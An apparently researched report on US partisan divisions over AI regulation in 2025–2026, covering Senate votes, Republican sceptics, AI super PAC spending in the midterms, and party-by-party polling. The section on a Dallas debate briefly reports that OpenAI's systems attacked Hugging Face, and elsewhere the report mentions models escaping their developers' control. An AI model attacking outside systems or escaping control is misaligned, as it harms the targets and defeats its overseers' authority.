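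### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

All 47 Democrats and independents and 52 of the 53 Republicans voted to remove the ban. The 52 included Cruz, who had written the Senate version. He had given up on it by then, so a senator who liked the ban gained nothing by voting to keep it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed Trump's larger bill, voted against removal.

The sides were much closer before the deal collapsed. Andrews counts only four Republican senators who vocally opposed the clause from the start. If every Democrat and independent joined them, they would have 51 votes, just enough to remove it. Blackburn's compromise put that majority in doubt, although another Republican, Susan Collins of Maine, co-sponsored the final amendment and could have taken her place. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that hours before the vote the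 ban had looked as if it might survive, as Brown and O'Brien report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025).

The senators who opposed the ban also had different reasons. Some Republicans thought their states had good AI laws, and some feared losing broadband money, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). Blackburn did not reject preemption in principle, but said Congress should first pass its own laws on children's safety and online privacy, according to a statement quoted in Hendrix's *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (2025). Cantwell also wanted a national framework. A senator could vote to remove the ban without thinking AI was likely to cause a catastrophe.

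The governors' letter is better evidence of a real split among Republicans. They signed it while the ban was still pending, and they opposed a provision in a bill their own president badly wanted. But governors of either party usually defend their states' powers, so the letter is stronger evidence of who they think should regulate AI than of how dangerous they think it is.

Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working for a ban. When supporters tried again that autumn, DeSantis objected that taking power from the states would let large technology companies run rampant. Congress again passed no ban, and Trump signed his order against state AI laws in December.

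### What Republicans have proposed instead

Republicans have passed AI laws, mostly against narrow harms. Tennessee's Republican-controlled legislature passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 with no votes against it. Texas enacted a broader AI law in June 2025, less than three weeks after Cruz published his plan to stop states from enforcing such laws. Among other things, the Texas law bans AI systems designed to encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes.

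In December 2025 DeSantis proposed giving Florida parents more control over their children's use of chatbots. He also wanted to let local governments block very large data centres and to stop electricity companies from passing the centres' costs on to residents. According to The Irish Times, he tried to push AI regulation through against the White House's wishes.

Cruz sponsored the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025, with two Republicans opposed. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and President Trump signed it. Cruz could support both this law and the ban on state AI laws because the law punishes a specific abuse, while the ban limits how states may regulate AI as a whole.

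Hawley has gone much further. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed one bill to ban AI companions for children and another to make developers of the most advanced models take part in a federal testing programme, which would examine dangers including loss of control. This is much closer to what AI safety groups want, but few other Republicans have joined him. Democrats run California and New York, the states that led the way in regulating the most powerful models.

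Near-unanimous votes against sexual deepfakes are therefore weak evidence of how the parties would vote on a law against catastrophic AI risk. Nearly everyone agrees that deepfakes are harmful and that the person who publishes them is to blame. There is no such agreement about how harmful a model that might one day escape its developers' control would be, or who would be to blame.

### The Humans First letter

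In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter asking him to test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies could release them. Humans First organized the letter, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made public on 18 May. Kremer, Bannon and Steinhauser signed it, as did Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Many of the other signatories were pastors, according to Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon petitions Trump to review new AI models before their release*.

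Besides raising concerns about children and jobs, they warned that advanced AI could help people design biological weapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They wanted the government to treat powerful AI as seriously as nuclear materials, which it strictly controls, and aircraft, which it certifies. They also appealed to populist feeling by accusing "unelected elites" of experimenting on the public.

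Some of Trump's most loyal supporters were now asking him to regulate AI more strictly than Biden, who had required companies to report on their most powerful models but never to get permission to release one. They were also asking for more than sympathetic officials would support. Axios reported that even administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval.

Not everyone who signed came from the populist right. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for years about the risk of AI wiping out humanity. The letter was therefore partly the work of an established AI safety movement looking for allies on the right, though that does not make the conservatives' concern insincere. Four days after the letter appeared, the institute released a poll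 in which 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Since the institute was campaigning for such testing, the figure needs support from independent polls. Voters who favour testing may also oppose giving officials the power to block a release.

On 21 May, three days after the letter became public, Trump postponed the AI order he had planned to sign. Fortune credited technology billionaires with persuading him. The version he signed in June left testing voluntary, so the signatories did not get their central demand.

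### A debate in Dallas

On 9 September 2026 Joe Allen debated AI with Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor, in front of a hard-right audience in Dallas. Allen compared data centres to an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants", and said they had already broken out and invaded other companies. The joke was based on a real event two months earlier, when OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face.

Smith (2026), in *AI loses a Dallas debate*, judged that the critics of AI won the debate. A room of committed activists is a poor sample of Republicans, but Allen's wording is interesting because it let his audience worry about AI without feeling that they were agreeing with Democrats. He described the danger of losing control of AI, which Wilcox and Sacks associate with the left, in the language of the right's favourite issue.

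Allen told Woolf that people look to politicians for signals about what to think. In his view, Trump was signalling that technology leaders would bring America a golden age, while Republicans such as Blackburn and Greene were signalling the opposite.

### Does the split keep AI from becoming a party issue?

The sceptics are good evidence that Republican politicians had not settled on one position on AI. Blackburn worked with Cantwell, Hawley with Blumenthal, and Bannon with Sanders. In September 2026 some Republican candidates in close races broke with Trump over AI. Party membership was a fair guide to a Republican politician's view of Trump, but a much worse guide to their view of data centres or state AI laws.

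The sceptics had little control over what the administration did. Although they opposed overriding state laws, Trump signed an order targeting those laws. He also chose voluntary testing of new models over the compulsory approval they had asked for. Kremer and others blamed the influence of Sacks and his allies. To counter them, some activists wanted the new AI czar to be Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pointed to the national security and financial risks of advanced AI. Trump gave the top job to Jay Clayton in October, but Bessent became one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force.

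Both observations can be true because Congress and the White House make decisions differently. A handful of Republican senators could block a bill by voting with the Democrats, and the tech right failed to get its ban passed in 2025 even with Trump's support. In the White House, the president decides, and the tech right had better access to him than the sceptics did. The sceptics could therefore stop a law they disliked but couldn't get the rules they wanted.

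The administration tightened its policy in 2026, but the sceptics deserve little of the credit. Officials had started to change the policy in April, after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, and the letter came a month later. They were also worried mainly about hacking, not about jobs, children or the place of humans in God's creation.

Conservative sceptics have a package of their own, which joins worry about AI to religious belief, nationalism and anger at technology companies, so the split within the party does not show that its members are judging AI by the evidence. Some sceptics may have started with the anger and then looked for dangers to justify it. But they had to contradict a president they admire to voice their worries, and people who only wanted to fit in with their party would have found it easier to keep quiet.

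Conservatives disagree about how long the two sides can stay together. *A fundamental split among Trump supporters*, in the evangelical magazine WORLD, called their alliance a "shotgun marriage" between people who value order and people who dream of leaving human limits behind. City Journal, which is friendlier to technology, describes the split as an old quarrel between libertarians and traditionalists, who have shared a party for decades and still need each other. If that is right, Republicans could argue about AI for years without either side leaving the party.

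## Did AI money in the 2026 elections follow party lines?

Two networks of super PACs did most of the spending on AI policy in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won control of Congress. One network wanted light AI rules and the other wanted stricter ones, but both backed Republicans and Democrats. Some of the largest donors were more partisan in their giving outside these networks.

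### Two networks with two arms each

Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other investors launched the political network Leading the Future in August 2025. It wants a single, light set of national AI rules that would override stricter state laws. At the launch, Fortune (2025) reported that the network would follow the approach of David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar. The network was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of writer Molly White's election-money tracker.

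The Public First network started a few months later to oppose it. Its leaders are Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's parent nonprofit and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). A spokesman said in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that the nonprofit may use the gift only to educate the public about AI policy. The gift could still help the network's campaigns indirectly by freeing other donors' money for them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also gave $1 million to the network's main super PAC.

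Each network has a separate group for each party. Leading the Future supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. It gave each group $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Public First supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy PAC and Republicans through Defending Our Values.

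This structure has a practical reason. "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate," Leading the Future's spokesman told NDTV Profit, and neither party usually has 60 of the 100 seats. A donor who strongly prefers one party may therefore still need allies in the other.

The networks also disagree less than their fights suggest. CNBC found that both support some safeguards, including protections for children online. Their main dispute is over federal preemption of state laws, but Carson accepts that a thorough federal law could replace them.

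### Which party got the money?

According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the elections and Public First, by its own account, spent more than $63 million. The federal filings collected by Citation Needed show smaller amounts because they cover only what super PACs spent directly for or against candidates for Congress. They leave out, for example, the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida. Citation Needed's *Public First* also stops at 22 October, so it misses the final days of the campaign.

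| Direct spending on races for Congress | Leading the Future, to 22 November | Public First, to 22 October |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $6.5 million |
| Supporting Democrats | $10.3 million | $15.6 million |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $0.8 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | $0 |

Leading the Future's spending leaned Republican and Public First's leaned Democratic, but much of this pattern comes from one Democratic primary in New York. Public First spent $13.2 million supporting Alex Bores, and Leading the Future spent all $8.2 million of its opposition money against him. Because this was a primary, defeating him did not help a Republican. Excluding the money spent on Bores, Public First spent $2.4 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans.

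Leading the Future leaned Republican, and more so as the election approached. Between the 9 July figures in Citation Needed's *Networks* and its November figures, its support grew by about $9.5 million for Republicans and $3.1 million for Democrats. More than half of the added Republican money went to one Senate candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina.

In some places, the networks' choices reversed party stereotypes. In Florida's 25th congressional district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, in the primaries, while Public First spent about $857,000 supporting the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. In Utah, Leading the Future spent $1.1 million on the Democrat Ben McAdams, and Public First spent almost $1 million on the Republican Celeste Maloy, who had introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

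### Why the win rates say little

A few days after the election, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported (85%) had won, according to NDTV Profit. Two of the other races were still undecided. Public First supported 17 candidates, and 10 of them (59%) won. Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that it spent its money better.

Many of its candidates were running in safe seats and would almost certainly have won without its help. Races like these can greatly inflate a group's win rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its win rate was therefore 91% overall but 56% in competitive races.

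The AI networks also mostly avoided close contests in November. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. In a district that one party always wins, the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress, so a network can change who speaks for a party on AI without changing which party holds the seat.

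Leading the Future did badly in the close races it entered for Republicans. Besides Graham, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana lost after each received more than $500,000 in support, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Republicans backed by Public First also struggled. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a count of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost.

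A bad year for Republicans explains the losses on both sides more simply than voters' views on AI do. If voters were mainly punishing candidates for siding with the AI industry, we would expect the Republicans whom Public First supported to have done noticeably better than the others. However, there were too few races for a proper test, and many voters probably didn't know who had paid for the ads.

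Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that the networks are spending to send other politicians a signal as well as to win elections. Leading the Future warns them that it will attack anyone who pushes for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First promises to defend them.

Winning candidates may not agree with their backers afterwards. Donalds endorsed state AI rules that Leading the Future's donors opposed, and McAdams called for federal guardrails to ensure AI develops "carefully and transparently".

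### Alex Bores in New York

The most expensive fight between the networks was the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made Bores, a state assembly member, its main target. He had helped write New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, persuaded lawmakers to weaken the law's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties before she signed it. Leading the Future supported that version but attacked Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter one, as CNBC reported.

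Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million for him, and all the super PACs that favoured AI safety rules spent a combined $19 million, by Rogelberg's count. Bores still lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Voters who wanted strict AI rules could have chosen either man, so the result is very weak evidence of how many voters wanted them.

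It is also unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin wanted that to be true, and Public First's millions could also explain the rise. He also noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate the defeat. The group cannot claim much credit for it, because Lasher had been expected to win and had other help, including $10 million from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg.

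The race may have cost the network further donations on top of the $8 million. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said through a spokesman in October that he would not give again.

### Darline Graham in South Carolina

In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Senator Lindsey Graham's sister Darline, a Republican running in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Graham died in July 2026, a month after winning his party's nomination for another term. The governor appointed Darline, who had never held elected office, to serve until the end of the year. With Trump's encouragement, she entered the special primary to replace her brother on the ballot and narrowly won it in August.

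Two of the network's super PACs, American Mission and Building the Future, spent $5.2 million supporting her, according to Citation Needed's November figures. Building the Future is a new committee for candidates who favour data centres. American Mission had already spent about $374,000 supporting her brother, which suggests the network wanted to keep a friendly Republican in the seat and would support either Graham.

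The Democrat, paediatrician Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". IBTimes UK's *Democrat Annie Andrews Crushes Trump's Senate Pick Darline Graham* (2026) reports that Andrews won by 50.6% to 47.2% with 93% of ballots counted. South Carolina had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1998.

Carson of Public First drew the lesson that "being pro-data center can't help you" in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). It evidently did not save Graham, but there were several other good reasons for her defeat. *SC elects first Democrat to US Senate in 28 years* (Wilson and Adcox, 2026) describes a bitter Republican split over her nomination. Supporters of Ralph Norman, the congressman she had beaten in the primary, urged conservatives to write him in, and Norman's son endorsed Andrews. Graham had also said in a debate that she was "not that informed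 on national security".

Andrews campaigned mainly on healthcare, the cost of living and ending the war in Iran to bring down fuel prices. Her technology policies included phone-free schools and stronger online protections for children.

*In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Graham ran about 10 points behind the Republican candidate for governor, so some voters must have objected to her in particular, not just to her party. They may have disliked her position on data centres, her inexperience, or the way Trump had picked her, but the result doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

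The AI money was only part of the spending in the campaign. Groups on the Republican side reportedly spent $27 million in total, and groups on the Democratic side spent $24 million.

### What the largest donors gave

Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in this election cycle and that Brockman and his wife Anna gave $50 million, in both cases mainly to Republicans. That description needs some qualification because Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million to Leading the Future, the Brockmans gave it $25 million, and about a third of what that network spent supporting candidates for Congress went to Democrats.

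Gifts to the parties themselves show more clearly which side a donor prefers. By April, Andreessen Horowitz and its partners had given about $8.5 million to Trump's super PAC and Republican campaign groups for Congress, and $188,600 to the Senate Democrats' campaign committee, according to Follow the Crypto, an earlier version of White's tracker. So the firm used a network with two arms to influence AI policy, but strongly favoured Republicans in its other donations. Two years after endorsing Trump, its founders still combined optimism about AI with support for Republicans.

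Elon Musk spent over $445 million on the elections, nearly four times the combined total of the two AI networks. About $224 million of that supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. But in September 2026 he publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow AI development, so his donations are a poor guide to his view of AI risk.

Musk's donations may still be a good guide to his priorities. He gave up nothing by endorsing Amodei's essay, while his money helped a party whose elected members usually oppose AI rules. Musk's beliefs differ from Andreessen's, but a Republican who wants to block those rules can benefit equally from either man's money.

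Conway, a Democratic donor, gave $500,000 to Leading the Future, then started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. Employees did not always back the same groups as their bosses. Staff at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First's main super PAC in the second quarter of 2026, even though OpenAI's president was funding its rival, Leading the Future.

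Wealthy donors can therefore support a party without accepting all of its positions. These cases may not be typical, though, because reporters tend to write about the largest gifts. A donation also doesn't show which of the party's policies the donor is paying for, and AI may not be one of them.

### Why the results cannot show what voters believe

Super PACs choose messages they think will win votes, and those messages may have nothing to do with AI. American Mission's Texas ad for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate, did not mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Although AI investors paid for the ad, persuading voters with it would not show what those voters think about AI risk.

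AI was also one issue among many. Rogelberg reported that people surveyed earlier in the year by the research firm Blue Rose ranked it 29th in importance out of 39 issues. The survey covered more than 6,000 people, but exit polls in November suggested that AI had come to matter much more. Voters who chose a candidate because of AI may have been worried about electricity bills near data centres rather than about losing control of AI.

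## How did Republican and Democratic voters see AI before autumn 2026?

In 2021 and 2023, Republican voters worried more about AI than Democratic voters did. By June 2025 the two groups were equally worried, and in 2026 Democrats seemed slightly more worried. Most of their differences over how dangerous AI is were fairly small by then, but they disagreed much more about regulation and whom to trust with AI.

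### From Republican worry to shared worry

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, 37% of all adults and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. The share among Republicans was about 15 points higher than among Democrats, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*.

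Concern about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, to 52% by August 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). It had grown by a similar amount in both parties since 2021, reaching 46% among Democrats and 59% among Republicans.

After that the parties moved in opposite directions. Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that by June 2025 the Republican share had fallen 9 points to 50% and the Democratic share had risen 5 points to 51%. The national figure barely changed. The near-equal shares may reflect a temporary crossing of the two trends rather than agreement between the parties.

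Democratic and Republican voters do not seem to have moved far apart since. In early 2026 and again that summer, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked what impact AI would have on the country over the next 10 years. In the first survey, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected a negative impact, and in the second, 41% and 36% did (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Each survey included only about 650 Democrats and 510 Republicans, so chance alone could shift the gap by 7 or 8 points. Democrats may have been a little more pessimistic than Republicans, or there may have been no difference.

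### The party gap by kind of question

Other surveys covered specific dangers and remedies. Ipsos (2023) asked about the future of humankind in a poll for Reuters, and *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar question from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. *Views of AI and data centers*, from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, covers regulation. On trust, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pew survey that repeated two questions from 2024. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the percentages by party for both years.

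In the table, "R +8" means the share was 8 points higher among Republicans, and "D +7" means it was 7 points higher among Democrats.

| Kind of question | Answer | Pollster, dates and sample | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | Agree that AI's uncontrollable effects "could be so harmful that it may risk the future of humankind" | Ipsos, 9–15 May 2023, 4,415 adults | 67% | 59% | R +8 |
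| Severe risk | AI will threaten the future of humanity | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025, national sample | 53% | 60% | D +7 |
| Overall worry | "More concerned than excited" about AI's increased use in daily life | Pew Research Center, 31 July–6 August 2023, 11,201 adults | 59% | 46% | R +13 |
| Overall worry | The same | Anderson and Bishop, 9–15 June 2025, 5,023 adults | 50% | 51% | D +1 |
| Overall worry | AI's impact on the U.S. over the next 10 years will be negative | Annenberg, 16 June–19 July 2026, 1,320 adults | 36% | 41% | D +5 |
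| Jobs | AI's impact on "employment and jobs" will be negative | Annenberg, the same survey | 50% | 66% | D +16 |
| Regulation | There should be more regulation "to limit its potential negative impact on society" | Navigator Research, 4–8 December 2025, 1,000 registered voters | 59% | 63% | D +4 |
| Regulation | The government should strictly regulate AI | Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | 54% | 66% | D +12 |
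| Regulation | The government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Annenberg, 16 June–19 July 2026 | 58% | 80% | D +22 |
| Trust in government | "Not too much" or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, 12–18 August 2024 | 70% | 54% | R +16 |
| Trust in government | The same | Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 adults | 61% | 74% | D +13 |
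| Trust in companies | "Not too much" or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, 12–18 August 2024 | 60% | 59% | R +1 |
| Trust in companies | The same | Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | 53% | 65% | D +12 |

### The future of humanity

In May 2023, Republicans gave more worried answers than Democrats to all four of Ipsos's questions about AI's dangers. For example, 58% of Republicans called AI bad for humanity, compared with 49% of Democrats. Reuters also found that 70% of people who voted for Trump in 2020 and 60% of those who voted for Biden agreed that AI could threaten humanity (Daily Maverick, 2023).

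These gaps are small by the standards of American politics. In the same survey, 81% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted a wall on the Mexican border.

Two years later, Democrats were more worried than Republicans in the survey by Eichen and colleagues. The reversal fits Pew's series, but the two surveys' questions differ too much to measure its size. Ipsos asked whether AI "may" put humankind at risk, and anyone who sees even a slight chance of that can agree. Eichen and colleagues asked about a stronger claim, that AI will threaten humanity. Neither question measured how likely people think a catastrophe is, so people who put the chance at 2% and at 50% might give the same answer. Still, most people in both parties agreed in both surveys.

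### Jobs, privacy and other everyday harms

Democrats and Republicans differed more about AI's effect on jobs than about its overall effect. They also differed about their own jobs. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. Part of this gap may reflect real differences in how exposed their jobs are to AI, since Democrats and Republicans tend to do different kinds of work.

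Across its two 2026 surveys, Annenberg asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect harm in every one. The gap was widest on the environment, already a party issue, where 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected harm. It was much smaller on mental health, at 52% and 46%. Clear majorities of both parties expected AI to harm privacy and children's safety online. The parties agreed on the main benefit, with 57% of each expecting AI to help medical research.

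Only 4% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats expected AI to have a positive impact on "U.S. competition with China", although the administration's main argument for light regulation is that America must win that competition. But the wording is ambiguous, because someone who thinks AI will make the rivalry more dangerous could call the impact negative and still expect America to win.

### How fast should AI move?

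In Pew's February 2026 survey, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said at about the right pace, and 2% said too slowly. Republicans and people who lean Republican made up 45% of the sample, so even if all the "too slowly" answers had come from them, only about one in twenty of them would have given that answer.

Hardly any voters in either party, therefore, supported accelerationism. Voters who were content with the pace of AI development might have opposed rules that would slow it, but they were also a minority.

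### Rules on AI

Republicans were less supportive of AI rules than Democrats, even when they were more worried about AI. In May 2023, 57% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats told Ipsos that companies should pay a penalty if they replace workers with AI. That August, Governing (2023) reported on a Pew survey in which 39% of Republicans and a quarter of Democrats thought government regulation of AI would go too far.

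The local officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed in 2022 and 2023 also differed more over policy than over AI's effects. Most expected more surveillance (83%) and more misinformation (69%), and far more expected AI to reduce local jobs than to increase them. But Democrats were more favourable than Republicans to rules that make AI systems safe and fair, retraining workers, stronger action against monopolies, and even subsidies for American chip factories. These differences over rules existed before the tech right combined opposition to AI rules with support for Trump.

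In 2025 and 2026 most Republicans wanted more AI regulation, but the gap between them and Democrats depended heavily on what pollsters asked. Navigator Research mentioned AI's possible harm to society in its question and found a gap of only 4 points. Annenberg, polling while Trump was president, asked people to judge what the government had done so far and found a gap of 22 points. A Republican who wants stricter rules may still hesitate to say that a Republican administration has done too little.

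In an Annenberg survey in the summer of 2026, only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said there was too much regulation of AI. The parties disagreed mainly over whether the government had done too little or about the right amount, with 31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats choosing "about the right amount." Because there were few federal rules on AI at the time, those respondents were accepting light regulation, though some may not have known that.

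Before Trump returned to office, his supporters also wanted more rules on AI. In September 2024 the polling company YouGov found that 66% of them, and 83% of Kamala Harris's supporters, wanted more regulation of the AI industry. Of the 40 industries in the survey, AI was the one Trump supporters most wanted to regulate. These figures come from Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI rules and collects polls that support its case.

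Eichen and colleagues argue that Democrats and Republicans are "of one mind" on regulation. They found that party made no significant difference once they controlled for other traits, including race, income, age and ideology. But ideology overlaps heavily with party, so controlling for it removes much of the difference they were trying to test. Their result suggests that the party label adds little to what ideology already predicts, but there is still a 12-point gap between ordinary Democrats and Republicans.

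Voters had not yet divided clearly by party over who should write the rules for AI. In early 2026, 15% of each party told Annenberg that the states should take the lead, while 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans chose the federal government. Most of the others were unsure. Republican politicians had by then spent almost a year fighting over state AI laws, apparently without giving their voters a firm view. But the question did not cover whether federal rules should override state ones, and a person could want Congress to lead without wanting to cancel state laws.

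### Trust in the government, or in whoever runs it?

The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points between August 2024 and February 2026, while the share of Republicans fell by 9 points. Trump returned to the White House during that period, and the parties' positions reversed just as they did on the budget deficit after Obama replaced Bush.

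A Pew survey from March 2025, two months after Trump took office, supports this explanation. Anderson and Bishop report that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Democrats trusted European regulators more than their own, so they had not lost faith in regulation itself.

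But Democrats also had reasons that concerned AI itself. Trump had cancelled Biden's order and was trying to block state laws. Someone who wants stricter rules could reasonably lose confidence in a government of either party that removes them.

The question about companies helps to separate these explanations, because the 2024 election did not change who controlled AI companies. If Democrats and Republicans had been reacting only to who ran the government, their confidence in companies should have stayed about the same. Instead, the gap moved from 1 point to 12 in the other direction, a swing of 13 points, compared with 29 points on government. The change of president probably explains much of the shift on government, but the parties' views of the industry also changed, perhaps because its leaders had become visibly close to Trump or because Democrats had grown more worried about what the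 companies were building.

Even so, most Republicans lacked confidence in both. With their own party in power, 61% doubted that the government could regulate AI effectively. Voters gave neither party much of an advantage on AI. In December 2025, 23% told Navigator Research that they trusted Democrats more on the issue and 25% said Republicans, while most trusted neither or didn't know.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and their reputations

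The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of 100 well-known American brands each year. Axios reported that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The partisan gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X. The gap averaged 2.3 points among the ten highest-rated companies, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

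OpenAI ranked 68th overall in 2026, the same as in Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024), so the ranking alone doesn't show the change in its partisan gap. Anthropic ranked 15th, with a partisan gap of just 1 point. The Washington Times (2026) noted that Anthropic was new to the poll that year, so there is no earlier gap to compare.

The Harris Poll bases a company's reputation score on qualities such as trust, character, business prospects and relevance to people's lives, so the score doesn't measure how dangerous people think its products are. A person might rate Anthropic highly because it warns about AI risk, because it stood up to the Pentagon, or because its chatbot is useful at work. Another might admire OpenAI's growth and still fear what it is building.

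The gap between the parties' ratings of Anthropic was small, even though Sacks had accused the company of spreading fear and promoting "woke AI". If Republicans had adopted his view, they should have rated it much lower than Democrats did. But many of them may never have heard his criticism. The Harris Poll collected its ratings between 13 February and 3 March 2026, early in the company's public quarrel with the Pentagon.

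The method also calls for some caution. Only people who said they knew a company could rate it, and each company received about 325 ratings, according to the methodology published by Axios (2026). Researchers at Caltech have found significant party gaps in awareness of AI companies, so the people who rate Anthropic may not be typical of their parties. If about 150 people from each party rated a company, a 1-point gap could not be distinguished from no gap or a gap of several points. The Harris Poll also changed its formula in 2026. It says this moved scores by only 0.1 points on average, but individual companies' scores may have changed more.

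In separate questions that spring, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. These answers fit the fall in Republican concern in Pew's series better than the reputation scores do, because the questions were about AI itself.

### Data centres

Opposition to data centres grew quickly in both parties in 2026. Between Annenberg's two surveys, the share who opposed new ones in their area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. This was the largest change on any AI question that Annenberg repeated.

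People seem to have judged data centres largely separately from AI itself, so their opposition to the buildings is a poor measure of how they see AI risk. Annenberg found that the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country did not rise in those same four months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that heavy users of AI were much less pessimistic about its effect on the country than people who never used it, yet 60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users opposed a local data centre. Seb Wride of Public First, a polling company that shares its name with the super PAC network, said instead that the opposition reflected "growing concern about AI in general".

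The party gap on data centres also varied. In July 2026, 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data centre within 3 miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. In an August poll, 56% of people planning to vote Democratic and 44% of those planning to vote Republican preferred leaving a piece of land empty to having a data centre on it, as reported in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank.

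### Who counts as a Republican?

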